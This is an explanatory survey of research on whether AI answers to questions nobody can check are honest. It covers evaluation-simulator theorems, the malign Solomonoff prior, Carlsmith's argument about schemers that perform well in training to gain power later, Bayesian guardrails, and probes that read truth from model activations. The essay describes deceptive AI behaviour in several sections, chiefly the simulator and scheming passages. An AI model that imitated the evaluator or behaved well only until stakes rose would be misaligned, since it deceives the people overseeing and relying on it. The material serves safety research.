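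The main illustration is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't record sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess about it. If the developers see only the same reports, they can check its answers about rainfall against the recorded values, but not its answers about sunshine. The score they give in training therefore cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

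An AI may be able to infer more than its developers can about a variable that is latent for both. For example, a drone may measure its surroundings with laser pulses and send the raw data to a human operator. Neither the drone's AI nor the operator observes the shapes of nearby objects directly, but the AI may be able to infer them from data the operator can't interpret.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. For example, suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When they are wrong and he follows them, his decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but ignores them because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. His decisions are also honest, although he had all the information he needed to get them right.

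Honesty in this sense also differs from calibration. An AI that considers rain 51% likely and one that considers it 99% likely both give the honest answer "rain". An AI that honestly reported its probabilities would still be miscalibrated if its beliefs were. A training method that guaranteed honesty would therefore rule out the human simulator, but not other versions of the restricted hypothesis.

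The difference between honesty and truthfulness can disappear for very capable systems. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI's observations are enough to determine the answer, and the AI is capable enough, then its best guess is always correct. The proof applies to almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances and the AI's answers affect nothing except its score. This seems to support the simple strategy of rewarding true answers in training and expecting honest answers afterwards.

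True answers in training may be consistent with more than one goal. Suppose an AI learns to classify pieces of code as correct or faulty, using labels from a human engineer who gets every training example right. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to the same behaviour on every training example, but to different behaviour on code with a fault so subtle that the engineer would miss it. Friedl and colleagues call a system with the second goal an evaluation simulator. The term is more general than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be another program.

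### Two theorems about feedback

According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. An agent is robustly capable if it gives the answers with the highest expected score, whatever the conditions. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict.

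Suppose 90% of code with a certain unusual feature is faulty, but the engineer approves 70% of it. An agent that knows both figures can expect the following results.

| Answer | Chance that it is true | Chance that the engineer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 90% | 30% |
| "Correct" | 10% | 70% |

The honest answer is "faulty", but "correct" earns the reward more than twice as often, so an agent that maximises its score will say "correct".

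If the engineer instead mislabels a random 10% of all code, the chance that he calls this kind of code faulty is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so the honest answer still earns the most.

The theorem is weaker in practice than the word "every" suggests, because it covers only agents with the highest possible score. If the unusual feature occurs in one piece of code in 1,000, an honest agent's expected score is only 0.04 percentage points lower (a thousandth of the 40-point difference in the table). Real training may not be precise enough to eliminate an agent for such a small difference. The proof also covers only the conditions in which the mistakes occur. An agent that copied the engineer's mistakes about this one feature and was honest about everything else would do equally well in those conditions.

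The paper takes its title from the second theorem, which allows the feedback to be perfect during training. The proof can be summarised in five steps.

1. Throughout training, the evaluator's verdict is the true answer. The goal of giving the true answer and the goal of giving the evaluator's answer therefore recommend the same behaviour under all training conditions.
2. There is at least one other condition under which the evaluator would be wrong, such as code with a very subtle fault.
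3. Some possible agent gives the evaluator's answer under all conditions. It gets the highest possible score in training but answers dishonestly about the subtle fault.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents with the highest possible score. By this Friedl and colleagues mean that it may produce any of them, for all the developers know.
5. The strategy may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

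The theorem rests mostly on the assumption of indifference in step 4. If training may produce any agent with a perfect score, and the evaluation simulator is such an agent, the conclusion follows immediately. The theorem is still useful because it shows that developers cannot solve the problem just by making the feedback more accurate or collecting more of it under the same conditions.

Friedl and colleagues sometimes describe their result more broadly, saying in their summary that no strategy based on feedback can produce an honest agent with certainty if it depends only on the agent's behaviour. This follows only with the assumption of indifference. A training algorithm might depend only on behaviour and still tend strongly to produce honest agents. If the developers knew that it always did so, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

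### What the theorems leave open

The word "may" in the second theorem could mean a chance of one in two or one in a billion. We could prove a similar theorem about Goodman's emeralds. If training doesn't favour any of the systems that correctly describe the emeralds examined before t over the others, it may produce one that calls the later ones blue. Hardly anyone would worry about this, because we think training is extremely unlikely to produce such a system. The evaluation simulator is more worrying because the evaluator produced the labels. But neither this fact nor the theorem gives a figure for the risk. Researchers could get better evidence by withholding answers they know and seeing how a trained system generalises.

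Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the case that Christiano and colleagues found most difficult, where nothing in the video model corresponds neatly to "diamond". Shared concepts should make honest reporting easier, so it is more striking that the impossibility result still holds. But if the AI has no concept of a diamond, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer. *Is ELK enough?* describes a related difficulty with some reasonable designs of video model, which would lead even a direct translator to answer "Yes" wherever the diamond was.

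The theorem applies only to indifferent strategies. One way to avoid indifference is to examine the AI's internal calculations as well as its answers. The penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to do this, but their counterexamples show that examining the calculations is not enough. Developers also have to know which internal features distinguish an honest system from a simulator.

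Developers may instead use what they know about the evaluator's faults. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model during training how biased each evaluator is, and later ask it to answer for an unbiased one. In a small test on one-digit sums, with training that rewarded agreement with the user, this reduced the rate at which the model endorsed wrong answers from 48% to 22%, though it failed in three of nine runs. The Alignment Research Center had already objected that, with this type of method, the model may learn how evaluators of each stated quality behave, which gives it no reason to answer correctly for an evaluator whose quality never occurred in training.

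The remaining possibility is a known bias in training. Developers would have good reason to expect honesty if they knew that their algorithm favours simple systems and that the honest system is simpler than any simulator with the same training score. Harris and colleagues cite some evidence for the first claim, from studies in which neural networks learned simple patterns before complicated ones. The complexity counterexample calls the second claim into question, because a translator for a large enough video model might be more complicated than a model of the people watching the screen.

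## A prior that favours short programs

The record doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses, so high odds for the unrestricted hypothesis have to come from the prior. One proposal is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and give more weight to shorter programs. This would penalise contrived exceptions without relying on anyone's hunches about a particular predictor. But a well-known group of theorems seems to show that no prior is better than any other.

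### The no-free-lunch theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. There are four possibilities for the other two: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever a learning method predicts, it gets both kinds right in one of these possibilities, only one right in two, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four possibilities, a method that predicts the last two kinds will be bad therefore does no better than one that predicts both will be tasty.

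David Wolpert, who published theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. People often choose between methods by cross-validation, holding back some of the data and picking the method that predicts it best. According to Wolpert, this has no more formal justification than picking the method that predicts it worst. He kept to this view in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he describes two scientists who use different learning methods and says there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

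The argument depends on giving all the cases equal weight, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose a predictor rated 1,000 unchecked statements at 80%, and every combination of true and false is equally likely. There is then a more than 99% probability that between 450 and 550 of the statements are true. Someone who starts from this distribution is practically certain of the restricted hypothesis on which half of the unchecked statements are true, so they aren't neutral between our two hypotheses, and no record could change their mind.

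Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same objection in general terms, following earlier critics who pointed out that learning is impossible in a universe where all these cases are equally likely. Wolpert had argued in response that the equal weighting is the average of all possible weightings, and that anyone who prefers another has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over weightings only repeats the assumption one level up, and that Wolpert has to justify his weighting as much as anyone else.

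A weaker result still holds. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it fails and another such method succeeds. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some generalisations over others before it sees any data. The textbook survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) says that learning is possible only if we exclude artificial cases. The theorems thus give no reason to start at either even odds or 9 to 1.

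### Giving each program a weight

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias that was supposed to suit every subject. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of k bits is 2^−k, and this is the program's weight. The probability of a string of data x is then the total weight of the programs that print it:

P(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all programs p that print x.

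To predict what follows 0101, for example, we compare the weight of the programs that print 01010 with the weight of those that print 01011. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a closely related definition, which mixes all the forecasting programs and gives each a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the program's shortest description.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains the main attraction of such mixtures. Suppose a forecaster who gives probability p to what happens loses −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at 50% and two bits at 25%. If a mixture starts by giving a forecasting program a weight of 2^−k, the mixture's total loss will exceed that program's by at most k bits, however long the sequence is. If a 500-bit program forecasts the weather very well, the mixture soon forecasts it almost as well. But the guarantee assumes that somebody enters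 every outcome, so it doesn't extend to unchecked questions.

For questions nobody has checked, we have only the programs' starting weights. Suppose the unrestricted program gives good answers to every question. The simplest restricted program adds a condition that makes it give bad answers to some group of unchecked questions. If the condition takes 10 bits, the restricted program has 1/1,024 of the unrestricted program's weight. The table shows the odds for other differences in length. It also shows what share of the unchecked statements given a probability of 80% we should expect to be true, if half of them would be true under the restricted program.

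| Length of the restricted program | Odds for the unrestricted hypothesis | Expected share true |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits longer | about a billion to 1 | 80.0% |
| 10 bits longer | 1,024 to 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 bits longer | 8 to 1 | 76.7% |
| The same | 1 to 1 | 65.0% |
| 10 bits shorter | 1 to 1,024 | 50.0% |

This prior seems to deal with emeralds very well. A program for "grue" is longer than one for "green" because it has to include a date. Picking one day out of the next 2,800 years or so takes 20 bits, which already makes the odds a million to one in favour of "green".

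### What can go wrong with the bits

The last row of the table is a real possibility. In the guarded diamond example, the restricted program imitates a human judge instead of adding an exception to the honest program, so it may well be the shorter of the two. Both programs would probably be millions of bits long, so their lengths are unlikely to differ by as little as 10 bits. If they differed by 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's prior would assign practically all the probability to one hypothesis, and we would have to know which program is shorter to tell whether that is good news.

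A program's length also depends on the programming language, which is Goodman's point about grue in another form. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu invents a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The command to print "Hello, world!" grows from 22 characters to 67. But Python also has a command, exec, that runs any text as a program. If we type each letter of exec ten times and put the ordinary print command in quotation marks after it, we need only 66 characters. This saves many more characters in longer programs, so nearly all the shortest programs in the new language use exec this way.

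Any general-purpose language can imitate any other in this way, so switching languages changes a program's length by at most the length of the imitation. But an imitation of only 100 bits could change the odds by a factor of 10^30. A language with a built-in command for "what a judge would believe" could make the restricted program the shorter one.

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior answer that people who start with different languages will agree once they have enough data. This is true of the sequence they are both observing. But if two hypotheses agree about all the data and differ only about unchecked questions, the original disagreement over them will last for ever.

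The number of possible exceptions is another difficulty. Suppose 300 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit conditions pick out only questions that nobody has checked. Each restricted program has a tiny weight, but together they have 29% of the weight of the unrestricted one. If there are no other hypotheses, the probability that the predictor fails somewhere is then about 23%, rather than 0.1%. The risk for any single question is lower. If each condition applies to a tenth of the unchecked questions, only about 30 of the programs fail on a given question, and their combined probability is about 2%.

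Finally, nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg connects this with an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which uses the same trick as the example of weather that defeats every deterministic method of calibration. For any computable method of prediction, there is a sequence that follows a computable rule but that the method never learns to predict. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior exist, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they undermine the reply about languages, because different approximations do not always come to agree.

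### Programs with inhabitants

The bit calculation assumes that a program that will fail must contain a condition specifying when. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that this assumption is false for Solomonoff's prior, and Xu's article develops the argument in detail.

1. The prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time, so a short program may simulate a whole universe for billions of years. Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He guesses that the rule, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction to read off one cell at intervals would take about 16 bytes.
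2. Intelligent beings with goals may evolve in such a universe.
3. They may realise that people in other universes use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions, and that their own universe is one of the programs in it.
4. They can then take control of the cell that supplies the output and make it match the data those people are collecting. With each correct prediction, their program gains weight relative to programs that predicted badly.
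5. When the people face an important decision, the beings switch to a prediction that serves their own goals.

Such a program would have an excellent record but fail on exactly the questions that matter. Xu argues that it need not be longer than a program that simply predicts well, because the beings decide for themselves to stop predicting well and nobody has to write that switch into the program.

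An honest program may not be much shorter than one that goes through another universe, because to predict what a camera will record, it has to single out that camera from everything else in our universe, which takes many bits. The beings can save some of these bits by concentrating on places where somebody is using the prior for an important decision. Xu guesses that they can ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. This would save them 30 to 40 bits, though he is unsure of the figures.

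Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. Beings with different goals might cancel out each other's influence, although Xu replies that the simplest universe might have most of the weight. It is also unclear how the inhabitants could find out which part of their world supplies the output, since nothing they observe depends on it.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises what may be the most serious objection. The beings could influence Solomonoff's prior, but they can't reason about it, because they live inside a computable program and so can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can simulate people who use some practical substitute. But a practical substitute would favour programs that run quickly, and the beings couldn't influence it because a program that has to simulate a universe before it makes its first prediction is extremely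 slow.

A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert advising a government alongside nine others can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. This seems right, but guessing what officials like is much easier than guessing what a stranger's camera in another universe will record. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former critic, gives the argument some credence but still expresses many reservations.

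The argument is too speculative for estimating how likely any real predictor is to fail, because nobody uses Solomonoff's prior. David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the prior isn't essential to the argument. One part of the argument certainly applies more widely. A system that has a goal and understands its situation may answer well until a question matters. It doesn't need a separate rule for this, so the extra 10 bits are a poor estimate of how improbable such a system is.

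### Counting the networks that fit the data

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it fits the training data, so we can ask what most of the networks that fit are like. In his 2023 report "Scheming AIs", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument of this type about schemers, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas few goals would lead it to perform well for other reasons. It concludes that more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, in which the many ways of being a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently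 capable systems with goals, trained by standard methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. If a network has learned the right yes-or-no answers for 64 of 128 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19 functions on the full set of inputs agree with those answers. Only about one in 220 billion of these functions also gets at least 58 of the other 64 inputs right. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost certainly do badly on new inputs. Real networks often do well, so training does not pick functions at random.

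The objection shows that counting functions is a mistake. Evan Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that we should instead count the settings of a network's parameters, or weight functions by their simplicity, and that the case for expecting schemers might survive this. Counting settings gives a different result because many settings produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. This approach no longer implies that networks will fail to generalise, but we must again ask whether the honest system or its rival is simpler.

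In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues measured networks' bias towards simple functions, using functions that give one answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. They set the networks' parameters at random and recorded how often each function appeared. Simple functions, whose lists of answers can be compressed a great deal, appeared much more often than complicated ones. When the researchers combined these frequencies with the training data using Bayes' theorem, they could accurately predict which functions trained networks would learn.

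There are far more complicated functions than simple ones, but the measured bias almost exactly offset this. Suppose there are 2^K functions of complexity K, each with a prior probability proportional to 2^−K. Every level of complexity then has about the same total probability. A randomly chosen complicated function has only a 1 in 2^64 chance of fitting 64 training answers, so the data eliminate nearly all of them. If the true function is simple, it fits the data and soon has most of the probability. Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random parameters, and the networks then generalised worse on simple functions.

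Mathematical work also supports this. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's parameters small already amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs. It also cites a 2025 proof by Arthur Jacot that relates parameter size to the size of the smallest circuit for the same task.

These results are good evidence against the most contrived restricted hypotheses, such as a network that fits the training data and gives random answers elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence against a network that imitates a human judge, because that may be simple too. The unseen inputs in Mingard's experiments also came from the same set of 128 as the training inputs, and differed from them only in that the researchers had left them out of training.

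*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises a more general doubt about explanations of this kind. Classical learning theory has theorems about simple classes of models, meaning classes that aren't flexible enough to fit every possible set of answers. If the sample is large, a model from such a class will probably do about as well on new cases as it did in training. These guarantees are useless for modern networks, which are too flexible. Researchers therefore point instead to the simplicity of the particular network that training selects. No theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new cases, so according to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

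Even the classical theorems assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues can take this assumption for granted, because nobody disputes it in the debate about why networks generalise. But the two hypotheses differ on whether it holds for unchecked questions.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how people might use language models safely, expresses the hope that training may be more likely to produce a system that only predicts than one with hidden goals, because predicting data is a simple aim. But it acknowledges that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, the model could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

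### Acting on the worst hypothesis that remains

If we can't justify extreme odds, we could try to act safely without them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action an AI system might take and blocks those that are too risky. The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates may hide a danger that only the correct member has noticed. Following the most worried member is safe, provided the committee first excludes theories that are too implausible.

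Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.99 and gives a 2% chance of harm, while another has a weight of 0.01 and gives a 90% chance. The weighted average is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90% = 2.9%. If the guardrail blocks actions with an average risk above 5%, it would allow this one. The cautious rule ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is 0.01 or less, the rule keeps the second theory and returns 90%.

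Bengio and colleagues prove that, under this rule, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true theory will never drop out, however much data arrives. While it remains, the highest estimate among the theories kept is at least as high as the true risk. For example, to be 95% sure of keeping a true theory with a prior weight of 1/1,024, we need α to be below about 1 in 20,000. When one theory has half of the total weight, up to about 14,000 theories can pass such a low threshold.

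They also have a less demanding rule, which multiplies each theory's weight by its estimate of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. In the example the products are 0.0198 and 0.009, so this rule returns only 2%. The rule becomes safe once there is enough data for the true theory to dominate, but this requires the theories to make different predictions about the data, and the restricted and unrestricted hypotheses do not.

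Bengio and colleagues discuss such a case. On one theory, a variable in the data records whether harm has occurred; on another, it records whether somebody has registered harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well and their odds don't change. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, because they come from the faulty record. The cautious rule with a small enough α keeps both theories until the first failure. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the system could avoid tampering from the start. A method that waits for evidence to favour one theory could not do this.

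However, the rule may block nearly every action. The researchers tested it in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which a player earns rewards for up to 25 turns but dies if a single reward is too large. At the start, 1,024 possible accounts of how the rewards worked were equally probable. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and players often died. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so players rarely died but earned little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the estimates.

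The problem would be worse outside the game. For any action that nobody has yet taken in exactly these circumstances, there is a theory that fits all the data and predicts disaster if somebody takes it now. We only have to add an exception to the ordinary theory. If the exception takes 10 bits, this theory has about 1/1,024 of the ordinary theory's weight, and more data of the usual kind won't reduce this. With α at 1 in 20,000, the rule would keep such a theory for every action and abstain from all of them. (If doing nothing also counts as an action, there is a theory on which that is disastrous too.)

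Raising α to 1 in 100 would remove these theories, but it would also remove any serious theory of the same weight. The rule is useful only if the prior gives contrived exceptions clearly less weight than serious dangers. If every contrived exception had a weight of about one in a billion and every serious danger had a weight of at least 1%, an α of 1 in 10,000 would exclude the exceptions and very probably keep the dangers. Length alone doesn't reliably separate them, because a contrived exception may take few bits and a serious rival, such as an imitation of a judge, may take many.

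The rule can even be less cautious than the average, because it keeps or drops each theory separately. Suppose the safe theory has a weight of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is split equally among 1,000 theories that each give a 90% chance of harm but disagree about the cause. With α at 1 in 1,000, all 1,000 drop out and the rule returns the safe theory's 2%, while the average is 10.8%. So whether the guardrail counts a danger can depend on whether we describe it as one hypothesis or many.

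Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. This would refute theories that imply the demonstrated actions are harmful. But no demonstration would refute a theory with an exception for the next action.

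## Experiments that checked answers withheld from training

Nobody can measure how well a predictor answers uncheckable questions, but researchers can imitate such questions by withholding some of the answers they know. They train a system on the other answers, then test it against the withheld ones. Paul Christiano described a simple design of this kind in 2021, and many later experiments have the same form.

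His example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text, although its training text contained few translations. People who know no French want to ask it about the grammar of French sentences, the literal meaning of words in them, and their tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad.

| | Grammar | Meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using it to predict the next word | trained | trained | trained |
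| Answering questions about it | trained | trained | left out |

The developers can check answers about grammar with a textbook and answers about meaning with a dictionary, but they cannot check answers about tone. So they train the model on five of the six cells and hope it also does well on the sixth. In an experiment, bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone to find out whether it does.

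The model must already represent something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. Bad answers would therefore suggest that it has the information but fails to report it. Christiano also deliberately kept the number of categories small. A model usually generalises better from a thousand varied categories than from three, but going from checkable to uncheckable questions is a large jump with few precedents.

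Christiano expected that training on grammar and meaning alone would not be enough, and suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still reject an answer about tone that merely translates a word. Rejecting such answers leaves models that describe the tone correctly and models that give plausible but false answers, and the hope is that describing the tone correctly is easier to learn. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of a strongly positive result.

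An audit shows how well one predictor does, while a series of experiments with withheld answers can show how often a training method produces predictors that do well outside their training. Knowing this could give us a better prior for a new predictor.

### Equal scores, different predictors

Training often leaves open which predictor it will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

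A simple example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns. An infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the case numbers. A rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population will have the disease at the peak, but with the second, only about 1.5% will. A program that fits the model to the early cases may return either pair, depending on where its search starts. To choose between them, we need other evidence, such as observations of how long patients stay infectious.

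D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 neural networks to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. The table shows their accuracy on new photographs of the same kind, on distorted versions of these, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and positions.

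| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

All 50 networks did well on ordinary photographs but not on badly distorted ones. They also differed in ways that the standard test could not reveal. Their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's standard score and its scores on distorted images, so choosing the network with the best standard score would not have helped. On average, two networks gave different labels to 16% of the standard images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

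Their experiment on eye disease is closer to the problem of calibration. They trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. The classifiers differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point for the last stage of training. The researchers withheld photographs from one type of camera for a later test. The calibration curves they show for two of the classifiers were nearly identical for each of the four familiar types of camera but markedly different for the fifth. The curves for the familiar types gave no reason to prefer one classifier to the other, yet the two could not both be calibrated for the new camera.

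D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another well-known kind of failure. Doctors often draw ink marks around patches of skin that they suspect are cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of such patches learned to rely on the ink. The ink does predict cancer in those photographs, so any network trained to do as well as possible on them would use it. We would therefore expect all the networks to share this defect, whereas underspecification makes them differ.

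This matters for uncheckable questions because we can compare several networks without knowing the right answer. If ten identically trained networks disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they are right. If the training data favoured networks that report what the human judges would believe, all ten might do so, and they would agree even where the judges were mistaken.

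### Good results with two explanations

Clymer, Baker and colleagues tried to predict how AI systems would do in areas where people cannot judge the results (*Generalization Analogies*, 2023). For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other. They compared this with testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel, where the conditions only resemble a real flight.

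These tests used reward models, which predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers use them to train other systems. Guessing would be right half the time. A version of LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, was right on 75% of hard visual puzzles after training on easy ones. After training on instructions to write Python programs, it was right on 84% of questions about American history.

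To separate poor generalisation from lack of ability, the researchers divided a model's accuracy on a new subject by the accuracy it could reach if it also had training examples from that subject. A model that scored 60% on history after training on Python, and 80% after training on history, would have used three quarters of its measured ability.

Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models tended to prefer text to which a language model assigns high probability, which usually means text like that on the internet. In most of the tests the better response was also the more probable one, so a model that scored text only by its probability could still do well. The result for Python and history may therefore not show that the model had learned to recognise good responses in general.

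The researchers therefore wrote instructions for which the two explanations make different predictions. One asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that anyone who used capitals would receive $100. A person on the internet might well use capitals to get the money. Reward models often failed when an instruction offered a reward for disobeying it, and some of their other mistakes also resembled human biases. A withheld test can therefore mislead us in the same way as a training record if two explanations predict the same results, and the researchers needed a test designed with a particular rival explanation in mind to tell them apart.

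The 15 hardest pairs became a public benchmark. Methods that work with the model's internal representations did better on these than ordinary training, but on 6 of the 15 they still scored close to chance or worse.

The 40% failure rate is hard to generalize because the researchers picked the 15 pairs for their difficulty. If the same methods succeeded on all 54 of the other pairs, they would fail on only 9% of the total. Applying either figure to uncheckable questions raises the same reference class problem as with forecasts, because we would have to know whether such questions are more like the 15 hard pairs or like the whole collection.

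The models of 2023 were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the exact percentages matter little now. But transfer is still incomplete. The model that Wu and colleagues taught to state its confidence in 2026 was trained without factual questions, and it was much worse calibrated on them than on maths.

### Reading answers from a network's internals

If a system's answers may be unreliable, perhaps we can read the truth from its internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and estimates some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add the results.

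In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes could recover the truth when a model's answers were wrong. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake if the name was Bob. In one set, for example, the model accepts a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 45 + 32 = 87 true and 45 + 32 = 77 false.

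The researchers trained their probes only on questions with Alice's name and then tested them on activations from questions with Bob's name. A probe that had learned to detect true statements would still give the right answers, but one that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them the wrong way round has an AUROC of 0. The researchers then calculated

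share of the gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the right answers to Alice's questions, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers to his own questions. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best result 0.79, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap.

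These results are encouraging, because the probes had no examples of Bob's mistakes. But Mallen and colleagues point out that on Alice's questions, the right answer and the answer the model was about to give were usually the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Probes on the middle layers usually detected the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes detected the model's answer instead.

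The researchers therefore suggest using the earliest layer on which a probe does nearly as well as it does on the best layer. This rule seems sensible, but it is based partly on their and others' earlier finding that middle layers generalise better, which they knew because they had the right answers. Someone probing a new model about uncheckable questions has to assume that the same rule works there.

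Two other types of probe needed labelled answers only to settle which end of their scale meant "true". They looked for a quantity that changes in opposite directions for a statement and its negation. These probes rarely copied the model's output, but they recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test. Training them on all the questions, including the difficult ones without labels, lowered this to 15% and 36%.

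Mallen and colleagues also tried detecting untrustworthy answers without deciding what the right answers were. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across all layers for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new question's scores departed from it. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. These versions may have detected Bob's name instead of his mistakes, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because the method worked less well on question sets where the two characters' answers hardly differed.

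Other studies have questioned what probes detect. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers had usually trained probes on one or a few datasets and tested them on similar ones, so the probes might have learned quirks of those datasets. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a study in which truth probes' scores correlated with sentence length and word frequency. It also mentions evidence that probes trained without labels fail when truth is not the most prominent feature of the text.

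Probes still do well on ordinary tests. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, probes identified false answers with at least 80% accuracy on every natural-language benchmark. These figures are for the best layer in each case, and finding that layer requires knowing the right answers.

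### Truth or the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to examine the ambiguity in training probes. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth about it if an ally asks and lie if a rival asks.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

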